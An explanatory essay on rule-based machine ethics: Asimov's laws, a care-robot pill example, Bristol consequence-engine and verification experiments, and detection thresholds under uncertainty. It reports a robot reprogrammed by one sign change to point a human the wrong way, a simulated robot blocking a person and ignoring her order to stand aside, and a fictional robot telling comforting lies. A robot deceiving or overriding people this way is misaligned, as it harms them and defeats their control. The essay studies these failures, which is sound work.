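# Can Machines Apply Moral Rules? The Limits of Perception, Prediction and Interpretation

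## What does applying a moral rule demand of a machine?

Machine ethics is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to make machines behave acceptably towards people. In rule-based machine ethics, designers give a machine explicit rules of conduct, and the machine checks its actions against them. The most famous rules of this kind are Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which he first set out together in "Runaround", a short story published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in March 1942. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the others.

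In Asimov's stories, the laws usually go wrong. In "Runaround", two men on Mercury casually order a robot, Speedy, to fetch the selenium that their life support needs. Speedy was expensive, so its makers had strengthened its Third Law, and something near the selenium pool could destroy it. At a certain distance the order and the danger balance, and Speedy runs in circles around the pool. The deadlock ends only when one of the men walks out into the deadly heat, which triggers the First Law. In "Little Lost Robot", robots wreck themselves trying to rescue people from doses of radiation too small to hurt them. Their owners respond by building a few robots without the clause about inaction. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight above someone, able to catch it in time, and then not catch it. Nautilus, in *Isaac Asimov Showed Us How to Avoid the AI Apocalypse* (2026), called it an irony of Asimov's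 legacy that many of his stories show how hard the laws are to apply.

### A care robot and a pill bottle

A less exotic case is a care robot that looks after an elderly woman at home. Its designers have given it the First Law, so it must not let her come to harm. She takes two tablets of a strong painkiller every six hours and had her last dose at seven in the evening. At nine the robot sees her reach for the pill bottle. She has forgotten the earlier dose, and a second one so soon would be dangerous. The robot can speak to her, call a nurse, take the bottle away or do nothing.

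Yale Scientific, a science magazine, uses the example of a similar robot whose patient refuses medication to explain when a machine needs moral judgment of its own. While the robot's duties are narrow, its designers can foresee the awkward situations and program a response to each. Once they can no longer predict what situations it will meet, the robot has to work out for itself how a general principle applies to a particular case.

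The First Law might fail to protect this woman for several reasons. It may be a bad rule. The philosopher James Moor pointed out in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) that the law might oblige household robots to roam the world preventing harm, or lead a robot assistant to obstruct its owner's plans because most plans carry some risk. These problems would arise even if the machine applied the law without mistakes. Or the robot may not obey the law. It might correctly work out that it ought to take the bottle, but leave it there because its programming gives more weight to another goal.

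The remaining doubt is whether a machine that has a good rule and will follow it can work out what the rule requires at nine o'clock in this bedroom. The field had already listed this as an open problem. Philosophy Now's *The Challenge of Moral Machines* includes the question of whether rule-based theories, Asimov's laws among them, supply practical procedures for judging an action. An observer who sees only that the robot stands still while the woman swallows the tablets cannot tell whether it misjudged the situation or disregarded the rule.

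### Built-in safety and explicit rules

Many machines are safe without applying any moral rule. A cash machine pays out the right amount and limits daily withdrawals, and a cockpit alarm warns the pilot that the ground is near. Moor calls such machines implicit ethical agents, because their designers have built the ethical consideration into the hardware or the program. An explicit ethical agent has general principles of conduct and adjusts or interprets them to fit the situation. Asimov's robots are explicit ethical agents, and Moor thought that researchers should aim for machines of this type. His classification also includes ethical impact agents, which are any machines whose actions help or harm someone, such as a digital watch that helps its owner arrive at appointments on time. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, also has consciousness, intentionality and free will.

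A pill dispenser with a time lock would be an implicit agent. It releases two tablets every six hours and so protects the woman from a double dose, though it contains no rule about harm. But it would fail her if her doctor telephoned one night to allow an extra tablet. Her care robot, which has the First Law and must work out what follows from it, is an explicit agent. In an earlier version of the essay, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), Moor conceded that the difference may sometimes be only a matter of degree. For example, if the dispenser were given an override for the doctor's call, then another for a weak pulse, and so on, the list of exceptions would eventually begin to function as a principle.

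Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) criticize Moor's classification in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field, because he never defined a moral agent and his levels do not separate machines by technique. But the classification has remained in use. Czyszczoń (2025) reassessed it against the European Union's AI Act, and Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* used it to classify a real robot that simulates its actions to estimate their consequences.

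In *Artificial morality*, Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005) divided approaches to building moral machines into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid, according to where the machine's good behaviour comes from. A top-down designer starts from principles that people already hold and translates them into a program. A bottom-up designer lets the machine learn, for example from thousands of recordings of nurses whose patients reach for medicine, each labelled by whether the nurse acted well. The resulting system might behave much as the First Law requires but contain nothing that corresponds to the law. Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that translation can lose or distort what people know, while a learning system can pick up the wrong rule or fail in cases unlike its training data. Of the 48 machines in their survey, most were top-down and a little under a quarter were hybrids.

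One machine can combine the two approaches. A robot with an explicit First Law may use a trained neural network to recognise the bottle. Nautilus reports that some of today's chatbots learn from large amounts of text, and that a loose list of written principles also shapes their learning.

### The case for writing the rules down

A regulator, or the patient's daughter, can read the First Law and object to it before the robot enters the house, but nobody can read the millions of numbers inside a neural network that way. Engineers can also check a rule-following program more strictly than by testing it. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe two methods. Model-checking software exhaustively confirms that a machine keeps to a set of specifications, and a logical proof shows that the system does what it should, given certain premises. Top-down systems are also predictable because they act on guidelines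 that someone fixed in advance. If the daughter later asks why a rule-following robot took the bottle away, it can cite the rule it acted on.

The idea of giving AI the Three Laws returned to public debate in September 2026, when the technology investor Tyler Winklevoss wrote that the leading AI companies could "hardcode" them into their models at once. Novak (2026) reported the post the next day in *Noted Brain Genius Tyler Winklevoss Thinks Isaac Asimov Already Solved the AI Apocalypse* and objected that there are countless ways to define "harm".

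These advantages apply to the rule and to the reasoning that starts from it. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that a proof assumes the specification is correct. It also assumes that its premises are true. Systems that use logic often need their input in logical form, so the reasoning begins from a statement such as "the patient is about to take her regular dose". If that statement is false, the patient can come to harm even though the proof is valid.

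### From the rule to the act

To act on the First Law, a robot must perform at least six operations. It has to perceive the situation, decide whether the terms of the rule apply to it, predict what each action or inaction would lead to, interpret the rule and the people involved, choose what to do, and act in time. An error in any of these can cause the robot to break the rule, even if it does the rest well.

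Suppose a lamp hides half the bottle and the robot's vision software labels the bottle as water. The robot can then do everything else correctly. It predicts that water will not harm her, decides that the best response to a woman having a drink is to leave her alone, and does so. She takes the second dose. The robot has broken the First Law by allowing a human being to come to harm, because the law makes no exception for errors of perception.

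Once the robot has correctly identified the bottle, it must still decide whether she is about to come to harm. It can't tell from the picture alone, because she makes the same movement several times a day, usually as a normal part of her treatment. This occasion differs in the time of the last dose, which the robot must have on record and connect with what it sees. If it classes the movement as a regular dose, it misses a case that the rule covers. A false alarm can also break the rule. If the robot takes the bottle away at one in the morning, when the next dose is due, it leaves her in pain. The robots in "Little Lost Robot" make this kind of error when they rush to save people from harmless radiation.

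The clause about inaction requires the robot to predict. It must estimate what will happen if it stays still and compare this with the likely result of everything else it could do. Suppose it predicts that a spoken reminder will make her put the bottle down, but she has taken out her hearing aid for the night. The robot speaks, waits for the reminder to work, and she swallows the tablets. Or suppose it predicts that she will let go when it pulls at the bottle, but she holds on and falls out of bed, so the robot itself has injured her.

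The robot must also interpret the law, which does not define "harm". If it counted only visible injury, it would not intervene even when it had accurately predicted damage to the woman's liver. A very wide reading causes problems too. In Asimov's story "Liar!", a mind-reading robot treats hurt feelings as harm and therefore tells people comforting falsehoods, which hurt them more in the end. The woman's remarks also need interpretation. If she says that she knows what she is doing, she may have made an informed decision to take an extra tablet, or she may be confused about the time. Here she is confused, and a robot that takes her remark for an informed decision will fail to intervene when it should.

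A robot that predicts outcomes accurately and interprets the rule correctly may still be unable to choose an action. Taking the bottle from her by force could bruise her wrist, the nurse is ten minutes away, and speaking may not work. The First Law forbids the robot to injure her or let her come to harm, but it does not rank these prohibitions for cases where obeying one risks breaking the other. A robot that weighs the two equally could hover at the bedside, much as Speedy circled the pool even though it understood its laws. Tolmeijer and colleagues list conflicting rules among the standing problems of rule-based systems. Designers can rank the rules, but the right order is hard to find, and writing in every exception instead produces an extremely long rule.

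The robot has to finish all of this before she swallows. If she needs five seconds to open the bottle and the robot needs eight to reach the correct decision, the decision comes too late. The deadline also limits the earlier operations, because a second look at the label or a longer simulation leaves less time to move the arm.

What the robot counts as harm determines what it should look for and which consequences are worth predicting, so the operations do not run in a strict sequence. A mistake in interpretation can also cause mistakes in perception and prediction.

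If a machine gets each of the six operations right 95 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all six right in 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent, of cases. At 99 per cent each, it gets all six right in about 94 per cent of cases, which at one such decision a day still leaves about 21 failures a year. These numbers are only an illustration, because real errors are not independent and some do no damage (a robot that mistakes the painkiller for bleach will still intervene). They do suggest that good scores on the separate operations are weak evidence that the machine will get all six right together.

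People go through the same operations and make the same mistakes; a tired night nurse can misread a label. So Moor rejects perfection as the standard. He proposes to judge a robot's ethical competence empirically, one area of decisions at a time, by comparing its decisions with those of humans or, better, by examining the justifications it offers. A robot could then be judged competent to handle one patient's medicines but not to act in the street outside her house. He took most seriously the objection that ethics depends heavily on common-sense knowledge, which computers largely lacked in 2009. He thought a robot without this knowledge would do worse than people in many settings but might do well enough in a limited set of situations.

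## What happened when Asimov's laws were built into robots?

Several research teams have built some or all of the Three Laws into working machines. Their experiments show which of the six operations the machine performed and which its builders had done for it in advance. Much of this work comes from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in England, where the roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues used small wheeled robots and a hole in the floor for their first experiments.

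### The consequence engine

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) used simple mobile robots called e-pucks. One, which they named A after Asimov, had to cross an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres to reach a goal. A square hole 60 centimetres across lay near its route, but existed only in software. A second e-puck, H, stood in for a human. It drove straight ahead, turned away from obstacles that its infrared sensors picked up, and could not detect the hole.

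A had an ordinary controller that could drive it without any ethical rules. A second program, the consequence engine, ran alongside the controller and simulated A's possible actions before A took one. Every half second, the engine took the current position and heading of both robots and simulated the next ten seconds for each action open to A, assuming that H would continue in a straight line. It recorded where both robots would end up. An evaluator then scored the danger of each outcome: 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. Finally, a piece of logic compared the scores and determined which actions the controller could take.

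Winfield and colleagues illustrate the scores with a human who is walking towards the hole and a robot that has four possible actions.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls in |

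The robot follows a single if-then rule. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses among the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action with the least dangerous outcome for the human. In the table, the human's scores differ and the lowest, 4, is for the robot driving into her path, so it drives there, even though the robot itself would have been perfectly safe standing still. The care robot could use the same rule to decide whether to risk bruising the woman's wrist, but only if someone had scored the bruise at 4 and the overdose at 10, because the First Law contains no such scores.

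Stating the rule this explicitly also makes it easy to find a gap. Suppose the human is in no danger unless the robot runs into her. Her scores are 0 for three of the actions and 4 for the collision. Because the scores differ, the robot must pick an action that scores 0 for her, and the rule allows it to drive into the hole or stand still.

The working robots used a smoother version. A could drive to any of 30 points on a grid around the hole and the goal, and each point's score was a sum of terms. One term drew A towards its goal. A second, stronger term applied only when the simulation showed another robot in danger, and it drew A towards that robot. Thirty points was close to the limit of the equipment. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 30 actions of ten seconds each in half a second. The e-puck's own processor was too slow for this, so a laptop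 ran the simulations over a wireless link.

On its own, A avoided the hole every time. When H was heading for the hole, A left its route and cut in front of H, triggering H's obstacle avoidance, which turned H aside. A then continued to its goal. This worked in every run. The predictions were rough because H never drove in a perfectly straight line, but the engine reran them from updated positions twice a second, and the errors shrank as A came closer. A crude model of another agent can therefore be good enough if the machine can keep correcting it. That requires a danger that develops over several seconds in full view, and a robot may not have that long if a woman already has the tablets in her hand.

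### Two people in danger

In the third trial, Winfield and colleagues added a second human stand-in, H2. Both stand-ins started at the same distance from the hole and pointed towards it. Over 33 runs, A rescued at least one of them in 19 (about 58 per cent), including both in 3 (9 per cent), and rescued neither in the other 14.

In one of the failures, A detected danger to both robots after 5.7 seconds. Its engine favoured neither, so A tried to rescue both and reached neither in time. After 14.8 seconds it turned back towards its goal because it was too late to help. The engine also kept no memory of its previous evaluation, so A had no earlier decision to stick to. Winfield's (2014) blog post about the experiment, *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, describes a similar run as "dithering".

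The rescues that did succeed depended on luck, so the 58 per cent figure reflects random variation in the arena more than the rule. The robots never started in exactly the same place or at exactly the same moment, so sometimes the engine detected the danger to one human first, and A was already on its way when the engine detected the danger to the other. After the first rescue, A faced a situation like the earlier trial with a single human, and it occasionally had time to rescue the second.

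Almost any tie-break rule, even "go to the one on the left", would probably have helped. Winfield and colleagues considered adding one but decided against it because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. Their decision was scrupulous, but leaving the rule out also had consequences for H and H2, and in 14 runs the robot saved neither.

Deadlocks can also arise when two machines predict each other's actions. *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021) describes two robots with consequence engines that approach each other from opposite sides. Usually one anticipates the collision first and changes direction. Sometimes both turn at the same time and do a "dance" before they get past each other. H could not cause this problem because it made no predictions about A. But a patient predicts what her robot will do, and she may move the bottle away if she expects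 the robot to reach for it.

### Humanoid robots with all three laws

The e-pucks had no law about obedience. In *An architecture for ethical robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) implemented all three laws on a NAO, a small humanoid robot. They put the laws in a separate "Ethical Layer", an ethical governor that checks the ordinary controller's proposed actions and can override them.

The design has four modules. The generation module lists possible actions, including some the controller would not suggest by itself, such as blocking somebody's way. The prediction module works out what each action would lead to. The evaluation module scores the predicted outcomes against the laws and can enforce or prohibit an action. The interpretation module is meant to justify the robot's choice to the people around it, for example by telling a woman that it stopped her from entering a room because it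 considered the room dangerous. Despite its name, this module does not interpret the laws. Vanderelst and Winfield built the first three modules and left the fourth for later. The journal version, *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017), reduces the layer to two modules, simulation and evaluation, and assumes that the ordinary controller will supply the list of actions.

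The arena measured 3 by 2.5 metres and contained two small tables, A and B. The experimenters could designate one of them as dangerous. A red NAO played the human. It walked towards one of the tables at no more than 3 centimetres a second and could speak one of two orders, "Go to location A" or "Go to location B". The blue NAO, which had the Ethical Layer, could walk at 8 centimetres a second.

The blue robot's software inferred that the red robot was heading for whichever of the two tables made the smaller angle with the direction of the red robot's gaze. It assumed the red robot would walk there in a straight line. It then considered five destinations for the blue robot: the two tables and three points spaced along the red robot's predicted path. For each destination, it calculated where the two robots would finish, given that both would stop if they came within half a metre of each other.

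The evaluation used the distance *d*, in metres, between a robot's predicted final position and the dangerous table:

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

A robot that ends up at the dangerous table scores about 0.08, one that ends up 25 centimetres away scores 0.5, and one that ends up half a metre away scores 0.92. The software treated the human as safe if her score was above 0.75, which corresponds to about 36 centimetres from the table. If she was safe and had given no order, an action's total was her score plus the blue robot's. Otherwise, only her score counted. The layer took control if the totals for the best and worst actions differed by more than 0.2.

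Four experiments tested the ranking of the laws. With no human at risk and no order, the blue robot abandoned its initial goal of reaching the dangerous table and went to the safe one. When the red robot ordered it to the dangerous table, it went there. When the red robot walked towards danger, the blue robot stepped into its path, although this put it closer to the danger than the red robot was. In the last experiment, the red robot again walked towards danger, but the blue robot had also been ordered to the other table. It disobeyed until it had stopped the red robot, and then carried out the order. All four experiments used the same code and differed only in the starting goals, the orders and the location of the danger.

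In the second experiment, the robot obeyed the order because the layer did not intervene. The order removed the robot's own safety from the total, and the red robot's score was the same for every action because it was standing still. The difference between the best and worst actions was therefore zero, and the controller continued to the table named in the order. The 2017 version gave obedience its own term, with +1 for an action that carries out the order and −1 for an action that disregards it.

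The laboratory setup handled most of the perception for the robot. Four overhead cameras tracked reflective beads on the robots' helmets and on the tables 30 times a second, and sent the positions to the computer that controlled the robots. The software never had to find a person in an image. The experimenters told it which table was dangerous, and the red robot had only two possible destinations and always turned its head towards its goal. A care robot with the same advantages would know exactly where the woman, her water glass and the pill bottle were, that the bottle was dangerous tonight, and that she was about to take whatever she was looking at. It would have little left to do except choose an action and carry it out in time, and the experiments show that a robot can do both under a strict ranking of the laws.

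Vanderelst and Winfield argue that their design could work outside the laboratory, and their example is close to the pill bottle. A robot, first described by the machine ethicists Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, reminds a patient to take her medicine. If she refuses, the robot should accept her decision as long as the benefit of the medicine and the harm of missing it are both below a set threshold. Vanderelst and Winfield think this rule is trivial to state in terms of consequences, and that the prediction is feasible because a health worker can supply the figures or the robot can query a database. This seems right for a missed regular dose. But the health worker is then making the prediction, and the robot only compares the figures with a threshold. The rule covers an accidental second dose two hours after the first only if somebody thought of that case beforehand.

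### Proving that the robot chooses correctly

A few trials in an arena cover only a few situations. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) observes that validating the ethical sense of robots like the NAOs takes expensive and careful experimentation. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) used model checking instead. They rewrote the consequence engine as a program so that a model checker could explore every possible execution.

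Their version ranks those affected, with humans above the robot, and eliminates actions in that order. It first adds up the severity of each action's predicted outcomes for the humans and keeps only the actions with the lowest total. From those, it keeps the actions with the lowest total for the robot. If several actions remain, the robot takes the one that brings it closest to its goal. This closes the gap in the original if-then rule. When the human is safe unless the robot hits her, the first step rules out hitting her and the second rules out driving into the hole. An action ruled out in the first step also cannot return, however much it would benefit the robot.

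Dennis and colleagues first checked the engine in a small simulated world, because a model checker needs a finite number of states. The world was a 5 by 5 grid with a hole in the centre. The robot could reach any square in one move if the straight line to it was clear, and each of two humans had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole at each step. The researchers verified that the robot always reached its goal. They could not verify that the humans always stayed out of the hole, because in some positions the hole lay between the robot and the person who needed help.

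They could prove a weaker property. Whenever the robot believes that the first human is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human, it never comes to believe that the human has fallen in. An equivalent property held for the second human. These properties concern the robot's beliefs because a model checker examines a program, and the program's only information about the world comes from the sensors or the simulator. A care robot that mistook the painkiller for water would satisfy such a property, because it would never believe that the woman was in danger.

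Another tool calculated that the first human never fell into the hole and the second fell in with a probability of 0.71875, even though the engine ranked the two equally. The robot always moved first to the same far corner, the closest safe square to its goal, and from there the hole blocked its way to the second human. Dennis and colleagues note that the result would have differed if the robot had chosen at random among equally good squares. The engine evaluated only one action ahead, so it could not account for a harmless move leaving the robot without a good move later.

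They also tested the engine without modelling a particular environment. They gave it four abstract actions and had the checker try every combination of four outcomes for each: human in the hole, robot in the hole, human in a collision, robot in a collision. This gave 16 combinations per action and 65,536 in total. In every case, the engine chose an action predicted to put the human in the hole only if all the other actions were predicted to do the same. No series of trials with real robots could give this assurance. But it covers only the choice among predicted outcomes, so it would hold even if the simulator's predictions were wrong.

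Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their engine will let the robot be destroyed rather than allow it to come slightly too close to a person. The engine also treats an outcome as equally bad in all circumstances. They expect this to be too simple for robots in the home, where a person's privacy can conflict with a duty to report.

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues applied this approach to physical robots again in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. They describe their controller as the first of its kind with formally verified ethical reasoning. It has a planner that devises interventions only when all the ordinary options leave the human close to danger, and a recorder, the "ethical black box", that logs each situation and decision for later inspection. They also added two rules below the Third Law. While the human is still far from danger, the robot prefers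 a meeting point where it will arrive early and wait, which leaves a margin for wrong predictions. When the human is close to danger, it prefers the shortest walk, because it may fall over on the way. These rules are mostly practical, but they support the First Law because a wrong prediction or a fall would stop the robot from protecting the human, as would a bad ranking of its options.

The verified part of this controller compares actions in pairs and picks the best one. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) points out that many ethical theories order the options in a similar way, and that engineers can then verify whether a machine picks the "least worst". The ordering must be consistent. If the rules rank a first action above a second, the second above a third and the third above the first, the controller built by Bremner and colleagues finds no best action and its selection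 rule does not apply. Bremner and colleagues accept that nobody can prove a robot will always do the right thing in the world outside the program, and claim only that a proof can show it acts for the right reasons.

### Lava, false alarms and failed rescues

In the NAO experiments, the robot could tell where the human was going. Alvarez, Berge and colleagues (2017), in *Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics*, a project by master's students at the University of Bergen, simulated a robot that did not know this. A "Human" walked to a fixed goal across a grid of 15 by 15 squares, some of which contained lava. Both moved one square at a time, so the robot could not rely on greater speed either.

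To program the First Law, they had to decide what its words meant on a grid. The robot injured a human if it moved into her square. It allowed her to come to harm through inaction if it made no attempt to stop her from stepping onto lava. Also in 2017, Kaminka and colleagues worked with molecular robots that had an equally narrow definition, in which "harm" was a chemical signal. A machine can detect harm directly when it is defined this way, because the designers have decided what counts as harm before the machine starts.

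The robot judged danger by the direction the Human was facing and her distance from the lava, measured in horizontal and vertical steps. Six squares away counted as low danger and four or fewer as high. When the Human's route led into the lava, the robot left its own route and blocked her. It also tried to stop her after Alvarez and colleagues reduced the lava to two squares and moved her goal so that she would pass close to the lava without touching it.

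Adjusting the threshold alone could not remove this false alarm. A smaller danger zone would reduce needless interventions but make the robot more likely to react too late. The robot could not rely on direction alone either, because a Human could reach the lava by a zigzag path without ever facing it. The underlying problem is that a person's position and direction can be the same whether she is heading into the lava or to a safe square beside it. The care robot has the same problem when a hand moves towards a pill bottle.

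Alvarez and colleagues regard the needless blocking as unethical because it restricts the Human's autonomy, yet it violates none of Asimov's laws. The Second Law would not help the Human, because the robot would ignore her order to stand aside, believing that obeying it conflicted with the First Law. By the same logic, a robot could keep its owners safe by never letting them leave the house, or by frightening them into staying in. Alvarez and colleagues consider widening "harm" to include the loss of autonomy or privacy. But the same action may feel like help to one person and interference to another, so the law would have to be adjusted to each user and would lose the simplicity that made it attractive.

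They also placed two Humans on a smaller grid. The robot went first to the one in greater danger or, if the danger was equal, to the one that came last in the program's list. Winfield and colleagues had declined to add this kind of arbitrary tie-break. It prevented a deadlock but did not guarantee a rescue, and in one illustrated run the robot failed to save the second Human. They report no success rates, so their experiments show what can go wrong but not how often.

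Their results led them to ask whether a robot that tries and fails to obey the law has broken it, and how much effort should count as enough. Under their own definition of inaction, such a robot seems to have complied, because it tried. By that standard, the dithering e-puck arguably obeyed the First Law in all 33 of its runs with two humans, but it obeyed in just three if the law requires that no human comes to harm.

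### One line of code

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), Vanderelst and Winfield had the NAO robots play a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two marked positions on the floor served as the cups. The red NAO again played the human, and only the blue one knew which position was correct. The blue robot could do nothing, walk to either position or point to either one, and its software assumed that the human would go wherever it pointed. With the ethical rule in place, it chose the action with the best predicted outcome for the human. If the human set off towards the wrong position, the blue robot pointed to the right one.

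Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the line of code that defines how desirable an outcome is. When the line counted only the robot's own outcome, the robot ignored the human and walked to the correct position itself. When they put a minus sign in front of the human's outcome, the robot waited until she was heading for the correct position and then pointed her to the wrong one. They concluded that engineering alone cannot prevent misuse and that governments will have to regulate such robots.

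In this experiment, the moral rule was a small part of the machine. The helpful robot and the harmful one used the same methods to track the human, guess where she was going and predict how she would respond to a pointing arm. The rule took up one line, and it worked only because the rest of the system and the laboratory setup had already reduced the situation to a few numbers.

Such machines therefore support only a modest moral claim. Robohub quotes the view that a robot with a consequence engine takes one kind of moral consideration into account, which is a much weaker claim than that it can choose the right action all things considered. Winfield told the magazine Elektor that his robots are "hard-wired to behave in the way they do" and, unlike adult humans, cannot choose whether to behave ethically. He also said that further progress would most likely require many kinds of advances in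 sensing.

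## Can a machine tell whether a rule applies to what it perceives?

In the Bristol experiments, overhead cameras supplied the position of every robot, and the experimenters entered in advance which table was dangerous. A care robot in a bedroom has to work out such facts itself. Its First Law is about harm to a human being, but its camera produces only a grid of coloured dots many times a second.

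### From sensor data to a statement

Software usually turns pixels into a statement about what is happening in several steps. A detector picks out the regions of the image that look like objects. A classifier gives each region a score for every label it has, for example 0.81 for "pill bottle" and 0.12 for "water glass". A tracker matches objects across successive images, so that the software can follow the same hand and calculate its speed and direction. A predictor extends the movement a second or two into the future. A care robot can then combine the results with its records, such as the time of the last dose, to estimate the probability that the patient is about to take a second dose too soon.

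Most rule engines accept only claims that are true or false, so the software converts each credence into one or the other by comparing it with a cut-off. If the cut-off is 50 per cent, the rule engine receives the same input for a credence of 51 per cent as for one of 99 per cent.

Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, call this conversion evidential reasoning. They found that case studies of existing machine-ethics systems mostly avoided the difficulty. Either the conversion was very simple, or the researchers had an "oracle" supply the facts in the right form so that they could concentrate on the later reasoning. Dennis and Fisher also doubt that one method will be enough. A simulator can predict a collision, but it is little use for judging whether an action threatens someone's free will, or whether a remark to a nurse would betray a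 confidence within a family.

Any mistake in this step carries over to the rule engine, which has no other access to the world. If the care robot's detector misses 5 per cent of dangerous reaches, the robot will fail to protect the woman in those cases, however good the rule and the logic are. Logic can expose an error only if it contradicts something else on record, for example if the robot has recorded the bottle as both empty and full.

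### How many alarms are real

Misses are only half of the problem. Suppose that 1 per cent of the woman's reaches for the bottle are dangerous, and that the detector raises an alarm for 95 per cent of the dangerous ones and, wrongly, for 5 per cent of the rest. It sounds like a good detector. But out of 10,000 reaches, 100 are dangerous and 9,900 are harmless. The detector raises 95 alarms for the first group and 495 for the second, so only 95 of its 590 alarms are real. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

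P(danger | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

Only about 16 per cent of alarms are real, because harmless reaches are so common that even a small error rate produces many false alarms. If she reaches for the bottle four times a day, the robot will raise about 86 alarms a year, 72 of them false, and will miss a dangerous reach slightly less than once a year.

The robot can judge a reach more accurately by taking into account when doses are given. A reach at one in the morning, when the next dose is due, is almost certainly harmless, while one at nine in the evening, two hours after the last dose, is much more suspicious. If half of all reaches that soon after a dose are dangerous, the same detector's alarms are right 95 per cent of the time. This improvement depends on the record of doses. If a visiting daughter gave her mother the seven o'clock tablets and did not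 log them, the robot will treat the nine o'clock reach as an overdue dose and rate it less likely to be dangerous than it would have without the record.

A second detector also helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. If both have the same error rates and both raise an alarm, the credence rises from 16 to about 78 per cent. But two cameras that view the same bottle past the same lamp will tend to make the same mistake, so the second alarm adds very little. The lava-grid robot at Bergen could not have removed its false alarms by looking twice, because a person heading past the lava looked just like a person heading into it.

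The share of dangerous cases also affects how to interpret test results, including those from safety benchmarks for robots run by language models. In a test where half the scenes are dangerous, the care robot's detector classifies 95 per cent of all scenes correctly, and 95 per cent of its alarms are real. In the bedroom, the same detector raises five false alarms for every real one. Designers can use a test score to predict performance in a home only if they also know how often the danger occurs there.

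### When to step in

An alarm that is probably false may still be worth acting on. Let *p* be the robot's credence that the reach is dangerous, *H* the harm that stepping in would prevent, and *C* the cost of interfering when there was no need. If the robot steps in, it risks a needless interference, with an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. If it holds back, it risks the harm, with an expected cost of *pH*. Stepping in is better when

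*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose an overdose counts as 100 units of harm. Asking the woman when she last took her tablets is a slight nuisance, which counts as 1 unit if the question was unnecessary. The threshold for asking is therefore 1/101, or about 1 per cent. Taking the bottle out of her hand is frightening and leaves her in pain if the dose was due, so it might count as 25 units. The threshold for taking it would then be 25/125, or 20 per cent. At a credence of 16 per cent, the robot should ask but not take the bottle. If a second, independent detector raises the credence to 78 per cent, the robot should take the bottle too.

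The formula assumes that stepping in always works and does no harm when the danger is real. If the question makes her put the bottle down only half the time, it prevents 50 units of harm on average, and the threshold for asking rises to about 2 per cent. False alarms can also become more harmful with repetition. A woman who must answer 72 unnecessary questions a year may stop listening or switch the robot off, and it would then be no help in a real overdose.

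Asking also gives the robot new evidence. Dennis and Fisher make a similar point about a robot in a smoker's home. People are allowed to smoke in their own homes, so the robot might first check that the owner knows the risks and, if so, not interfere again. A machine that can easily gather evidence does not have to choose at once between doing nothing and using force.

These numbers all come from outside the detector. Somebody has to decide how much worse an overdose is than a frightening struggle over a bottle, and the patient may disagree with her daughter or the manufacturer. Choosing the threshold is therefore a moral judgment, even if an engineer enters it as a setting.

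### Absolute rules and small risks

The First Law has no obvious place for such a threshold. It sets no minimum likelihood of harm, and it gives no measure of how bad a missed danger is compared with a false alarm, which we would need to calculate one. If any chance of harm counts, the robot must act even when its detector raises no alarm, because about one in 1,900 of those reaches is also dangerous. It would then take the bottle away every time, and she would never get her painkiller. If harm must be certain to count, the robot will never act, because its credence never reaches 100 per cent.

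The formula leads to the same difficulty. If preventing harm comes before everything else, *H* outweighs any possible *C*. As *H* grows without limit, *C* / (*C* + *H*) falls towards zero, and the robot must step in on the slightest suspicion. But untreated pain and a bruised wrist are also harms. Every option carries some chance of a forbidden outcome, so a law that forbids all such chances rules out every option.

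Philosophers have studied this problem in human ethics. An absolutist moral theory forbids certain kinds of act whatever good they would do. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) asked how such a theory should apply when nobody knows whether an act is of the forbidden kind. In their example, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. He may be doing it on purpose, or he may be unaware of the danger. If he is unaware, shooting him would be intentionally killing an innocent person, which the theory forbids.

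An absolutist could set a limit on the risk, and allow the shot only if the chance that the skier is innocent is below, say, 5 per cent. Jackson and Smith object that such limits give inconsistent answers when there is more than one act. Suppose two skiers on different slopes each threaten a different group, and each has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. Either shot is within the limit. But if the chances are independent, the probability that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84 per cent. The theory therefore forbids shooting both skiers, although a person who does so performs only the two acts it permits.

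*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008) defends deontology, the family of theories that judge acts by duties and prohibitions. Its defence rests on individualism, the idea that a prohibition on killing protects each person separately. On this view, what matters is each skier's own chance of being innocent, which is 4 per cent. The 7.84 per cent chance that at least one of them is innocent is not the risk of wronging either skier individually, so the theory can ignore it and permit both shots.

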